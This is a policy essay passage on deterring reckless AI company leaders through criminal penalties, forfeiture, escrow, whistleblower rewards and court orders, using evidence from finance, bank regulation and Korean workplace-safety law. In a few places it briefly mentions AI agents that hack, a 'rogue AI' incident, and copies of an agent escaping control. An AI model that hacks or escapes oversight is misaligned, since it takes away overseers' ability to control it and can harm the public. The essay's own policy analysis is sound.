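Another study, by Leonce Bargeron, Kenneth Lehn and Chad Zutter (2010), found that American companies took fewer risks after the Act than comparable foreign ones. This would be encouraging for AI if the threat of prison were the reason, but the Act also created a new regulator for auditors, required companies to check their internal controls and gave independent directors more power. Enron's collapse had also frightened boards and auditors, which might have made companies more cautious even without the Act.

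In the summer of 2002, American regulators ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem (2007) found that share prices hardly reacted to whether a company's leaders had sworn. The oaths may have added little because investors already knew which accounts were doubtful or did not consider an oath good evidence.

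### Bankers whose banks fail

Britain has the law most like a crime of reckless AI development. A senior manager at a bank commits an offence only if he takes a decision, or fails to prevent one, while aware that it might cause the bank to fail. His conduct must also fall far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in his position, and the bank must fail as a result.

Parliament created the offence after the 2008 crisis. Taxpayers had rescued several banks, and no senior banker had gone to prison for running one badly. The parliamentary commission that proposed the offence expected convictions to be difficult but hoped the threat would "give pause for thought" to the people in charge.

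The offence took effect in March 2016, and prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone with it, though they have had few opportunities. Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary collapsed in 2023, and the Bank of England arranged its sale to HSBC for £1, but the trouble had begun at its American parent.

Large British banks have been more stable since the law took effect. But they must also hold much more capital than before the crisis, and regulators must approve their senior managers and can fine or ban them. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the bank regulators, reviewed these rules in 2020, most of the firms it surveyed said behaviour had improved. Bankers are far more likely to face the regulator than a criminal court, so the wider rules probably account for most of the improvement. Nobody has measured the effect of the criminal offence separately.

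Large bank failures are also too rare to provide much information. If a country has one every fifteen years, even a law that halved the risk would take many decades to show a clear effect. The same would be true of a criminal law that applied only after an AI catastrophe.

### Workplace deaths in South Korea

South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act has produced more data because hundreds of workers die in accidents there every year. The Act covers business owners and "responsible managing officers", in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation (*Serious Accidents Punishment Act*, 2021). It links an accident to how the company managed safety, as Hwang (2024) explains in *Initial decisions on the Serious Accidents Punishment Act*. If a worker dies, an executive who neglected safety duties faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $670,000).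 The Act has applied to workplaces with at least 50 employees since January 2022 and to those with at least five since January 2024.

Prosecutions took time to build up. The number of people indicted rose from 12 in 2022 to 185 in 2025, and courts sentenced 100 people in 2025, according to Herald Business' *National Assembly Library publishes data report on serious industrial accidents* (2026). A few sentences have been heavy, including the 15 years a trial court gave the head of the battery maker Aricell in September 2025 after a factory fire killed 23 workers.

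Of the 39 executives and managers whose convictions became final in the first half of 2026, 36 received suspended prison sentences and only one went straight to prison, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea’s industrial accident disclosures flag contractor safety risks* (2026). If convicted AI leaders were equally unlikely to serve time, the 8.4 per cent chance of prison estimated earlier would fall to about 0.3 per cent, too low to outweigh even the $1 billion gain from avoiding a six-month delay.

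Deaths fell slowly at first, from 644 in 2022 to 605 in 2025. This official series begins in the same year as the law, so it has no earlier figures for comparison. Older data in *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) show that the death rate was falling long before the law, from 15.56 per 100,000 insured workers in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021, a drop of nearly three-quarters.

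Park, Woo and Lee compared enterprises that the law covered with those it did not yet cover, from 2017 to 2023, to separate the law's effect from the existing trend. They found no significant reduction in injuries or deaths, though occupational disease declined in construction. Their data end two years after the law took effect, when courts had sentenced only a few dozen people, so the study mostly measures the effect of a new law that employers had hardly seen enforced.

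Later figures look better for the law. At the smaller workplaces it began to cover in 2024, fatal accidents fell 7 per cent, from an average of 371 a year in the two years before to 345 a year in the two years after. At workplaces with fewer than five employees, which remain exempt, deaths rose from 88 in 2024 to 116 in 2025. The numbers are small and cover different periods, so the contrast is weak evidence at best that the law reduced deaths.

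Workplace deaths in South Korea then dropped sharply. In the first nine months of 2026, 366 workers died, compared with 457 in the same period of 2025 and 510 in 2022, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026). Deaths from falls decreased by 38 per cent. Manufacturing was an exception, partly because a fire in March killed 14 people.

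The timing suggests that inspections did more than the threat of prison to reduce deaths. The Act was already four years old, but the government had expanded inspections only in the second half of 2025, particularly at smaller and riskier workplaces. The Korea Herald's *Workplace deaths hit record low in Q1, driven by small businesses* (2026) reported that the whole improvement in the first quarter of 2026 came from smaller workplaces, while deaths at larger ones stayed at 54. Deaths at larger workplaces fell later in the year, but indictments had also multiplied by then, so employers may have been reacting to both inspections and indictments.

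A slump in construction is the main rival explanation. New building projects fell by about 24 per cent in 2023 and another 6 per cent in 2024, according to BizHankook. The number of construction workers with employment insurance had fallen for 38 months in a row by September 2026, Segye Ilbo reported in *산재 사망 첫 300명대… 강력규제 통했나*. The labour ministry replied that the number of building sites had grown. The slump also does not easily explain why construction deaths at the exempt workplaces rose from 49 to 70 in 2025, unless work had moved to very small contractors.

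President Lee Jae-myung said in October that punishing people after the fact has little effect, and that the state should penalise companies heavily for failing to take precautions. This is essentially the argument for a conduct offence. But the new penalty his government published the same day, a fine of up to 5 per cent of operating profit, applies only to companies where at least three workers have died within a year.

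### Three executives who went to prison

Very few people with fortunes like those of the AI founders have gone to prison in the United States. The closest comparison is Changpeng Zhao, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In November 2023 he pleaded guilty to failing to maintain proper controls against money laundering. According to prosecutors, he had told employees it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". Prosecutors asked for three years in prison, and in April 2024 the judge sentenced him to four months.

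Forbes estimated Changpeng Zhao's fortune at about $33 billion at the time. He paid a $50 million fine, or 0.15 per cent of that. Binance paid another $4.3 billion, and most of this also came out of his wealth if, as Forbes believed, he owned about 90 per cent of the company. He had to step down as chief executive but kept his shares. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

Zhao lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, but travelled to Seattle voluntarily to plead guilty. His plea agreement let him appeal any sentence longer than 18 months, which gave him some idea of the worst he was likely to face. He apparently preferred a short time in prison to living as a fugitive while the case threatened his company. The price-fixers, by contrast, chose to avoid prison at any price, or said they would.

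No one can know how much of Zhao's fortune came from breaking the law. If half of it did, and he had log utility, even the certainty of four months in prison would have deterred him only if he would have given up half his wealth to avoid it. He could not have known his sentence would be so short, since the maximum was ten years, but future founders know that he got four months.

Don Blankenship, who ran the coal company Massey Energy, had much less money at stake. He earned $17.8 million in 2009. In April 2010 an explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 men. Blankenship was a domineering manager who received frequent reports of safety violations, and prosecutors used his memos and recorded phone calls to show that he had put coal production first. In 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards but acquitted him of lying to investors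 and regulators. The safety offence was a misdemeanour, so the judge could sentence him to no more than a year in prison.

Of the executives discussed here, Stewart Parnell ran the smallest business and received the longest sentence. His company, the Peanut Corporation of America, had sales of about $25 million a year. It knowingly shipped peanut products contaminated with salmonella, sometimes with false test certificates. When a delay over test results threatened a sale, Parnell wrote "just ship it". The salmonella outbreak in 2008 and 2009 killed nine people and made more than 700 ill. In 2015, when Parnell was 61, a judge sentenced him to 28 years in prison.

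| | Money involved | Prison sentence | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changpeng Zhao | Fortune of about $33 billion | 4 months | Kept his shares; $50 million personal fine |
| Don Blankenship | Pay of $17.8 million in 2009 | 1 year | Kept most of his wealth; $250,000 fine |
| Stewart Parnell | Company with sales of about $25 million a year | 28 years | Company bankrupt |

Larger sums went with shorter prison sentences because the sentences depended on the crime prosecutors could prove. Federal sentences for fraud grow with the size of the loss and the number of victims, and Parnell's emails and false certificates made his fraud easy to prove. Bankman-Fried's 25-year sentence fits the same pattern. Blankenship's jury was not convinced he had lied, and prosecutors did not accuse Zhao of defrauding anyone. An AI leader might therefore face decades in prison for hiding alarming test results,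 but only a year or none for openly taking the same risk.

### The executives who obeyed

Studying people who went to prison is a poor way to find out whether prison deters. Suppose 100 executives are tempted to commit a crime, the threat of prison stops 90 of them, and prosecutors catch three of the other ten. Newspapers will report on those three and on none of the 90 who were deterred. The three are also likely to be unusual, because overconfident or desperate executives are the hardest to deter. Hammond's cartels are valuable evidence because they left a trace of a crime that executives had decided not to commit.

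Price-fixers may be a better guide to AI leaders than the difference in wealth suggests. A manager with $2 million who expects an extra $100,000 in bonuses from price-fixing would become 5 per cent richer, as would a founder with $20 billion who avoids a six-month delay. If both have log utility and would give up 90 per cent of their wealth to avoid prison, they break even when the chance of prison is 2.1 per cent. The cartel evidence is therefore relevant to the ordinary commercial pressure to release a model on time.

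Evidence from price-fixing cases tells us much less about a founder who expects to become ten times as rich than about an ordinary manager, who can't expect a similar gain from fixing prices. The manager also has more to fear from a conviction in one respect, because he needs another job after prison.

Hardly anyone in these studies thought that breaking the law would do great good, either. A price-fixer does not believe that his cartel will cure diseases or keep a dangerous technology away from a dictator, so his G is close to zero. The paramilitaries in Northern Ireland are closer to AI leaders in this respect than any of the executives are, although they had no companies to lose.

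## Ways to change the balance, and their side effects

Changpeng Zhao spent four months in prison and kept his shares. Lawmakers who want a stronger threat could lengthen such sentences, take away the gain (U), or raise the probability of punishment (p). If a leader goes ahead despite the threat, a court may still be able to stop him.

### Taking away the gain

The founder in the earlier example has $20 billion and log utility, and he would give up 90 per cent of his fortune to avoid a long sentence, so D is 2.30. The table shows the chance of punishment above which he refrains.

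| What he loses on conviction | Fortune grows by 5% | Fortune doubles | Fortune grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| His liberty, but not the gain | 2.1% | 30% | 100% |
| His liberty and the gain | 2.1% | 23% | 50% |
| His liberty, the gain and 99% of his original wealth | 0.7% | 9% | 25% |

Forfeiture, the taking by the state of property connected with an offence, therefore matters most when the gain is large.

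In the last row, the founder keeps $200 million. Losing 99 per cent of his wealth has a disutility of ln(100), or 4.61, which brings the total disutility, including prison, to 6.91. Money probably matters less in prison, in which case adding the two losses overstates their combined effect.

Losing the gain and 99 per cent of his original wealth would be worse for this founder than losing the gain and going to prison. The break-even probabilities would be lower, at 1, 13 and 33 per cent. If a disaster bankrupted the company, however, a court would have little left to take.

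A risk-neutral founder is much harder to deter. He would pursue a tenfold gain unless the chance of punishment was above 83 per cent, even if punishment meant losing his liberty, the gain and 99 per cent of his wealth.

### How much a court may take

The US Constitution forbids excessive fines, and some forfeitures count as fines. Hosep Bajakajian failed to report that he was taking $357,144 out of the country. The trial court fined him $5,000 and ordered him to forfeit $15,000, but the government wanted the full amount. The Supreme Court refused in 1998. It held that a punitive forfeiture must not be "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offence, according to the legal text *Constitutional Protections*. The Institute for Justice's *The Excessive Fines Clause* explains that the maximum fine for his offence was $5,000 and that the Court thought he had done little harm.

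Sam Bankman-Fried's $11 billion forfeiture is the best test of how this rule applies to a billionaire. At a hearing in November 2025, the appeal judges suggested that the sum might be unconstitutionally large (Weld, 2025, *2nd Circ. Hints Bankman-Fried's $11B Forfeiture Is Overkill*), but they upheld it the following June. They explained that under the law "the size of the forfeiture depends on the amount of a defendant's gains", rather than on moral culpability (Courthouse News, *Second Circuit denies Sam Bankman-Fried's bid to overturn FTX crypto fraud conviction*).

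The order is also a personal money judgment, according to American Bankruptcy Institute's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, so Bankman-Fried owes the $11 billion whether or not he still has it. A similar judgment against an AI founder could be collected from what the founder earns at a later company.

A law that took an AI founder's gain would therefore be fairly hard to challenge, but one that also took 99 per cent of his original wealth would be easier to challenge. The 99 per cent would come to $19.8 billion, about 79,000 times the usual $250,000 limit on a felony fine. The government had asked Bajakajian for about 71 times his maximum fine. Congress could lower the ratio by setting much higher fines for endangering the public, and courts give some weight to its view of how serious a crime is. Courts may also uphold forfeitures that look harsh. In *Jouppi v. State* (2025), the Alaska Supreme Court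 let the state take a pilot's airplane because he had flown a passenger with beer to a village that bans alcohol.

Prosecutors would also have to work out how large the gain was. If a company's shares rose by 40 per cent in the year after an illegal release, some of that rise might have come from the release and some from a booming market. Congress could instead require the founder to forfeit all growth in the value of their shares between the crime and its discovery, but that might take far more than they gained by breaking the law.

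### Escrow, clawback and debt-like pay

Under an escrow rule, an outside trustee would hold a founder's shares for, say, ten years and release them only if the company had complied with safety law. The regulator could have the shares withheld without proving a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Escrow would also stop founders from selling most of their shares before a problem came to light, as executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman did.

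Holding the shares in escrow also makes a founder with log utility more cautious. Suppose he has a $20 billion stake and can take a gamble that will either double or wipe out the value of the shares he still owns. If he has sold half the stake, he will accept the gamble when its chance of success is above 63 per cent. If nearly all his wealth is still in shares, the chance must be above about 86 per cent. Escrow would not make a risk-neutral founder any more cautious.

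Clawback rules make executives return money they have already received. American rules require listed companies to recover excess bonuses paid in the three years before they corrected their accounts, even if the executives did nothing wrong. But these rules would not apply to the unsold shares that make up most AI founders' wealth.

Debt-like pay is a fixed sum that an executive receives later, provided the company can still pay its debts. Because the sum doesn't grow when the company does well, it gives the executive something to lose without giving him more to gain. Suppose a risk-neutral founder has $10 billion in shares and a promise of another $10 billion in ten years. He considers a project with a 60 per cent chance of doubling the value of the shares and a 40 per cent chance of bankrupting the company. Ignoring the delay, it is worth

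0.6 × ($20 billion + $10 billion) + 0.4 × $0 = $18 billion

He refuses because he already has $20 billion. If his whole stake were in shares, the same project would be worth $24 billion to him and he would accept.

Rangarajan Sundaram and David Yermack (2007) studied executive pensions, which work in a similar way, at 237 large American companies. Chief executives with more debt-like pay ran their companies more conservatively. But cautious people may prefer pensions, so the pay may not have caused the caution.

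Nineteenth-century banks in New England offer better evidence that people take less risk when they could lose their own money. Bank presidents owned many of their banks' shares and could lose up to twice what they had invested. New laws then protected the property of women who married after a certain date, so bankers who married later had less family wealth at risk. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2019) found that banks run by the men who married later borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more money in the depression of 1873–1878. The effect was larger when the wife was richer. These banks were small and had no deposit insurance, so their customers watched them more closely than most people can watch an AI company.

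Debt-like pay would do little to restrain a founder who expected his shares to be worth a trillion dollars. A "windfall clause" addresses that case by committing companies in advance to donate much of any extremely large profit, with no conviction required. If the clause left a founder with $20 billion of a $180 billion gain, the break-even probability of prison would fall from 50 to 23 per cent with log utility, or from 91 to 53 per cent with risk neutrality.

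*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) found in a theoretical model that companies would benefit from joining a windfall clause under a wide range of conditions, and would join more often when the race was more dangerous. The clause would do less to restrain a founder who mainly wanted power or already planned to give the money away.

### Making punishment more likely

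Reporting duties could currently do the most to help prosecutors discover an offence. A House bill introduced in June 2026 would make frontier developers report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand the reporting of safety incidents. Democrats won both chambers in November, so such bills may have a better chance next year.

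Congress could also use government contracts. A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report acute national security risks within 72 hours and to recertify their security information every 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

Investigators will also need evidence of what happened. According to Roll Call, Marius Hobbhahn of the research group Apollo Research recommended at the Senate hearing in September that companies preserve their agents' "chain of thought", the reasoning they write as they work. He also wanted outside evaluators to work inside companies during development.

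**Whistleblowers.** Employees may know about a danger long before regulators do, but they can lose a great deal by speaking up. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the story reached the press.

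Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if the company has broken no law. California's SB 53 protects such reports only if the danger could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, Sayidali and colleagues write. Grassley tried to fast-track his bill in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

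The bill would not pay whistleblowers a reward, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. Its payments fell steeply to $60 million in its 2025 financial year, a drop that Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) links partly to closer scrutiny of claims.

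*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) recommends similar or larger rewards for AI whistleblowers. At least 57 per cent of the whistleblowers in its case studies suffered retaliation. Money motivated only about a quarter of them, but just four used a procedure that could have paid them. All 30 cases came from lists of well-known whistleblowers, so the study provides little evidence about people who stayed silent or whose warnings nobody noticed.

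A percentage reward for a whistleblower is worth nothing if the only penalty is prison. If a court also confiscated a $1 billion gain, a 10 per cent reward would be $100 million. Altman has said Meta offered some of his staff that much to change jobs, so a smaller reward might not tempt a senior researcher with a career to lose. Beri and Baker add that the reward must stay below the penalty. Otherwise a whistleblower and an offender could plan the offence together and share the profit.

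Even a well-paid whistleblower may come forward too late. At least two-thirds of those in the study first reported the problem within a year of discovering it, and half of them first told someone inside the organisation. A company could train and release several AI models in a year.

**Safety certifications.** Congress could require a chief executive to sign a statement before each major release. This would reduce the "many hands" problem that Krook describes by making one person responsible for finding out about any dangers.

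It would be better for the chief executive to certify facts, such as which tests the company ran, what the results were and which staff warnings remained unresolved, than to promise that a model is "safe", which would be nearly impossible to test in court. The heads of the testing and security teams could sign for their own parts first, which would give prosecutors a record of who knew what. To avoid another acquittal like Richard Scrushy's, the law could also punish an executive who signed without making reasonable checks.

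In September AI companies signed a White House commitment to internal controls and audits, which President Trump called "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that the companies could choose to stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). A certification law could make a named executive personally responsible for the same controls.

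Suppose that reporting duties and whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery from 50 to 80 per cent, and certifications doubled the chance of a charge from 30 to 60 per cent. With the other assumptions from earlier unchanged, the probability of prison would be

p = 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 26.9 per cent

That is more than three times the original 8.4 per cent. It would deter the founder with log utility from doubling his fortune, provided he lost the gain on conviction. If he also lost 99 per cent of his original wealth, it would be just enough to deter him from a tenfold gain. But if judges suspended nine out of ten prison sentences, p would fall to about 3.4 per cent.

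### Stopping a leader who was not deterred

Incapacitation prevents a person from repeating an act by removing the ability to do it. It can work on a leader who loves risk, doubts that anyone will catch him, or believes he is saving the world.

Suppose a founder plans ten dangerous training runs, each with a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 18 per cent. If a regulator stops him after the third run, that chance falls to 6 per cent, which is the risk from the three runs that went ahead.

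**Removal from office.** A company's board can dismiss its chief executive, but it can also reinstate him. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned during a scandal on 12 November 2026. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the following days, and the board, under pressure from Trump, reinstated him 11 days after he resigned, as Lau and colleagues recount. Neither case involved a conviction, but both show how hard it can be to keep a famous leader out of his company.

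A court order would be harder to reverse. Courts can already ban people who break securities law from running public companies. But the effect depends on which roles the order covers. After the SEC accused Musk of misleading investors in 2018, he agreed to step down as chairman of Tesla for three years but remained its chief executive.

A ban could also follow a short prison sentence. Polinsky and Riskind found that if offenders discount the future more heavily than the government does, prison should come before supervision in the community. Offenders then discount the harsher part of the punishment less because it comes sooner. A leader could spend a year or two in prison and the next ten under supervision, with a ban on running an AI company.

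**Loss of voting control.** A founder who controls most of the votes could obey a ban on running the company and still keep his influence by choosing a loyal successor. To prevent this, a court could transfer his votes to an independent trustee or convert his special shares into ordinary ones. He would keep most of his money, making it harder for him to argue that the penalty was excessive. Losing control would also matter a great deal to a leader who wants power more than wealth.

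**An order to stop.** A court order can stop the company itself, whereas replacing the chief executive may achieve little if the new one faces the same pressure to win the race. Hawley and Murphy's bill would let federal and state attorneys general sue to block developers and operators who commit or attempt a hacking offence, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Courts can grant temporary orders within days, but a criminal trial may take years.

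Prison could support such an order. A judge can jail someone who disobeys a court order and hold him until he complies, so a founder who refused to shut down a training run would face prison almost immediately and with near certainty. Even a risk-neutral founder would gain little by refusing if the authorities could also cut off the data centre's electricity.

All these measures have to come in time, because no court can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded or be sure of finding every copy of an agent that has escaped. Someone must also be able to see enough of what the company is doing to notice the danger, which is another reason to require reports.

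### Concealing incidents

A law that punishes leaders for accidents may encourage them to hide the accidents. Harsher penalties for hiding them are not necessarily enough to prevent this. Suppose reporting an incident brings a 20 per cent chance of one year in prison, while hiding it brings an 8.4 per cent chance of five years. In Polinsky and Shavell's example of someone for whom the first year is by far the worst, one year has a disutility of 200 and five years has a disutility of 240. The expected disutility is

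- **Reporting:** 0.2 × 200 = 40
- **Hiding:** 0.084 × 240 = 20

He hides the incident even though the sentence for hiding it is five times as long. He would report it if prompt reporting protected him from prosecution.

Aviation regulators use this approach. American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Denmark introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting in 2001. Its air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to a 2003 account by Peter Nørbjerg. The system probably did not make flying more dangerous, so most of the increase must have come from incidents that controllers would not have reported before.

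Pilots have a strong reason to report near misses because they may die in the next accident. AI executives may have more to lose from bad publicity, so immunity alone might not persuade them to report. Immunity should cover only honest mistakes, or a reckless leader could escape punishment by reporting each violation after profiting from it.

Personal liability does not always lead to concealment. In the version of the New England study published in 2021, Koudijs and colleagues found that bankers with less of their families' wealth at risk were slower to admit losses and made more fraudulent loans. Bankers with more to lose had a reason to deal with bad loans before those loans ruined the bank. But they were liable for the bank's debts, not for admitting that something had gone wrong.

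### Losing the cautious leaders

Even a careful leader may worry about being wrongly imprisoned. Suppose two founders each have $20 billion, would give up 90 per cent of it to avoid a long sentence, and see a 2 per cent chance of a wrongful conviction if they stay in charge. For a cautious founder with log utility, this risk is as bad as losing about $900 million, compared with $360 million for a risk-neutral founder. An overconfident founder may ignore it. The cautious founder therefore has the strongest reason to resign, and he would keep his shares if he did.

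Research on company directors suggests that tougher rules change who takes the job but do not leave it unfilled. James Linck, Jeffry Netter and Tina Yang (2009) studied American boards after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act and other reforms of the time. Directors' pay rose and insurance premiums doubled, while boards became larger and more independent. New directors were less likely to be serving executives and more likely to be lawyers, financial experts or retired executives. The study did not measure directors' attitudes to risk. Outside directors are also easier to replace than the founder of an AI company.

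Lawmakers can reduce the problem by making the crime easy to avoid. A leader who reports test results honestly has little to fear from a law against hiding them, but more to fear from a vague duty to prevent all serious harm. For broader offences, the law could protect anyone who followed the conditions of a licence and disclosed new dangers promptly.

False accusations also weaken deterrence directly, because a leader is deterred by the difference between his chance of prison if he breaks the law and his chance if he obeys it. If the two are almost the same, he gains little by obeying. Beri and Baker report that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to only 47 people. An AI whistleblower office would therefore need enough staff to separate the few useful tips from the rest.

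### Moving abroad

A company could avoid an American law by moving its research to a country without such a law. The research would still be dangerous, and American inspectors would find it harder to monitor.

Moving an AI company abroad would not necessarily put its leaders out of reach of American prosecutors. Congress could apply the law to anyone who offers a dangerous model to American customers, wherever they trained it. An AI founder whose shares trade on an American stock exchange would still have a business to protect, as Binance founder Changpeng Zhao did when he travelled to Seattle to plead guilty.

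Leaving the United States would also be expensive, and some federal laws would still apply to American citizens abroad. A founder who renounced his citizenship would generally owe tax as if he had sold all his shares, which could cost nearly $5 billion on a $20 billion stake. His company would have to find new data centres, persuade its researchers to move and perhaps give up government contracts. Beri and Baker suggest offering special visas to foreign whistleblowers, which would help investigators learn about violations overseas.

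These replies work best for large companies that want American customers and investors. They would not stop a small group of researchers from leaving to start a new laboratory elsewhere, especially if a foreign government paid for it.

### Abandoning useful work and losing ground to China

Leaders who fear prison might abandon projects that would have done more good than harm. Fear of lawsuits sometimes has a similar effect on doctors. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan (1996) studied elderly Americans with serious heart disease and found that laws limiting doctors' liability cut hospital spending by 5 to 9 per cent, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. The threat of lawsuits had apparently led doctors to order treatment that did little for their patients.

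However, liability does not always discourage innovation. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) found that American manufacturers introduced more new products as their expected liability costs rose from low to moderate levels, probably because they redesigned products to make them safer. Only very high costs reduced innovation. In their New England study, Koudijs and colleagues also tested whether bankers' liability discouraged innovation among about 1,000 manufacturers. Companies were more likely to adopt steam power in counties with more bank capital, but how much of their own wealth the bankers had at risk made no difference. Steam power was already a familiar technology by then, so this is only weak evidence about lending for something as uncertain as AI.

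None of these studies involved prison, which a leader cannot insure against or pass on to customers. Prison could therefore have a larger chilling effect than money damages. But frontier AI might also do unusually great harm. A law that delayed useful AI by six months, at a cost to society of $500 billion, would be worth having if it reduced the chance of a $16 trillion disaster by more than about 3 percentage points. Both dollar figures are assumptions, and nobody knows whether either is realistic.

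Heavy liability could also slow American companies. If Chinese companies do not slow down too, the United States might lose both its lead and its influence over how others use the technology. RedState considers it too soon for heavy liability while the United States and China are in what it calls a "cyber-arms race".

Congress could try to slow Chinese companies too. Members of both parties want to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Current policy is less strict. Licensing records released in November show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, although none had shipped by then, according to Lau and colleagues. A government that fears losing the race could tighten those controls before deciding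 that punishing reckless developers at home is too risky.

The objection also applies much more to some offences than to others. A ban on training more capable models would directly slow American companies, but a law against lying about safety tests would require little of an honest company beyond the time to write the report.
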